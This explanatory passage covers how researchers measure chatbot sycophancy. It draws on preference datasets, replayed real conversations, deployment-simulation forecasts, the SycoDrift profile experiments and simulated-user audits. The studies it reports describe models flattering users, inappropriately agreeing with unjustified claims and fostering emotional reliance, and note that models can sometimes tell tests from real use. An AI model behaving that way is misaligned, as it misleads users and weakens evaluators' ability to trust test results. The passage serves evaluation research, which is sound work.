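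Later research partly supports OpenAI's explanation that user feedback can reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between model answers. In one, Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a difference of 8.6 points. The difference was 10.6 points in the second dataset and only 1.5 in the third.

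Much of this preference was harmless, because people often favored agreement with correct claims. But when users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while people in the third dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. That dataset was designed to study diverse values and used annotators from five countries, so the bias seems to depend on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

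Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that training can amplify a small bias. They trained a small Llama model with automated judges whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness. Models whose judges emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often than the others after 10 steps, and 2.95 points more often after 1,000 steps. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

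### Replaying real conversations

Developers can now test a new model on conversations that users had with an older one. Anthropic's version, which it calls stress-testing, uses conversations that users shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models were sycophantic. The new model continues each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own, which makes the test hard because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

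The comparison may overstate the new model's improvement. If some conversations were included because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, that model would look worse than it usually is, much as a harmful revision rate looks worse when the tester keeps only lucky first answers. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from its new training data on relationships, because many other things changed between the models.

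OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses ordinary conversations instead of known failures. OpenAI takes a recent conversation, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader counts several kinds of bad behavior in the new replies to forecast how often each will occur, and OpenAI compares these forecasts with the rates after release. It analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or about 7.

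These tests are also hard to recognize. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all of the traditional tests.

The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists the 20 behaviors OpenAI tracked, and sycophancy is not among them. The closest is emotional reliance, which means encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's actual rate of 12.6, but the rate after release was 32.1.

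The method replaces only one reply, so it can't track a dependence that builds up as the user and the model respond to each other. This limit may not explain the miss, because Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

OpenAI's sycophancy rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because one company counts replies and the other counts conversations. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being sycophantic, 64% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one sycophantic reply (1 − 0.95²⁰).

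Outside researchers can instead replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat. When OpenAI tried this, its average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. But Jain and colleagues point out that WildChat averages only 2.5 turns per user, which makes it a poor source for studying long relationships with a chatbot.

### Can a tester randomize a whole conversation?

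A conversation history or a memory is arguably just a longer cue, which a tester can randomize in an audit or conjoint experiment like any other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that a model shouldn't simply endorse. They gave the messages to 14 models with different combinations of a one-paragraph user profile and a long conversation. The table shows the change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with the message alone.

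| Earlier conversation | No profile | Profile of the same user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +7.0 |
| Unrelated technical questions | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| Conversation with the same user | +1.7 | +3.5 |

A different user's profile made little difference, so the 7-point effect depends on whose profile the model sees. The profile added 7.0 points on its own but only 1.8 after a conversation with the same user, perhaps because the conversation already contained much of the same information. A test of the profile alone would so overstate what it adds for a long-standing user. All 14 models agreed more when given the profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

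Randomization works well for measuring how a given context changes the next reply, but less well for studying how a conversation develops. The earlier replies in a fixed history usually come from another model, so a test may give a frank model a flattering history that it would never have produced itself. That history can influence the next reply because models tend to continue in the manner of the replies they are shown, a tendency that Anthropic's stress tests rely on.

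Simulated users can respond to what the model writes. A tester can randomize the user's personality or first message and observe the whole conversation. Klem and Peters describe an audit by Kirgis and colleagues in which a language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. Overt praise in GPT-4o's replies averaged 1.98 on an intensity scale through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 scored about 0.8 in both.

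The result then depends on whether the simulated user reacts as a person would. Hitz and colleagues found that models exaggerated the influence of friends when imitating survey respondents, and they might also exaggerate how readily people accept flattery. The tester should at least check whether simulated users push back, change the subject and end the conversation roughly as often as real users do.

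A developer can also randomize the product itself, for example by turning off stored memories for half of the users who agree to take part. This would show how people really react over weeks or months, but rare harms take a lot of data to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in emotional reliance from 12.6 to 32.1 cases per 100,000 replies would require about 92,000 replies from each version, and more if the same users contributed many of them. Few outside researchers have access to that many replies.

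These experiments can test only the cues that researchers think to vary. Reading real conversations can suggest more. For example, Anthropic noticed that users often give a lot of one-sided detail. An experiment can then vary the amount of detail. Developers also can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a model they expect to harm them. Anthropic proposes interviewing users later to learn what happens to them after a conversation, but those interviews would have no randomly assigned comparison group.
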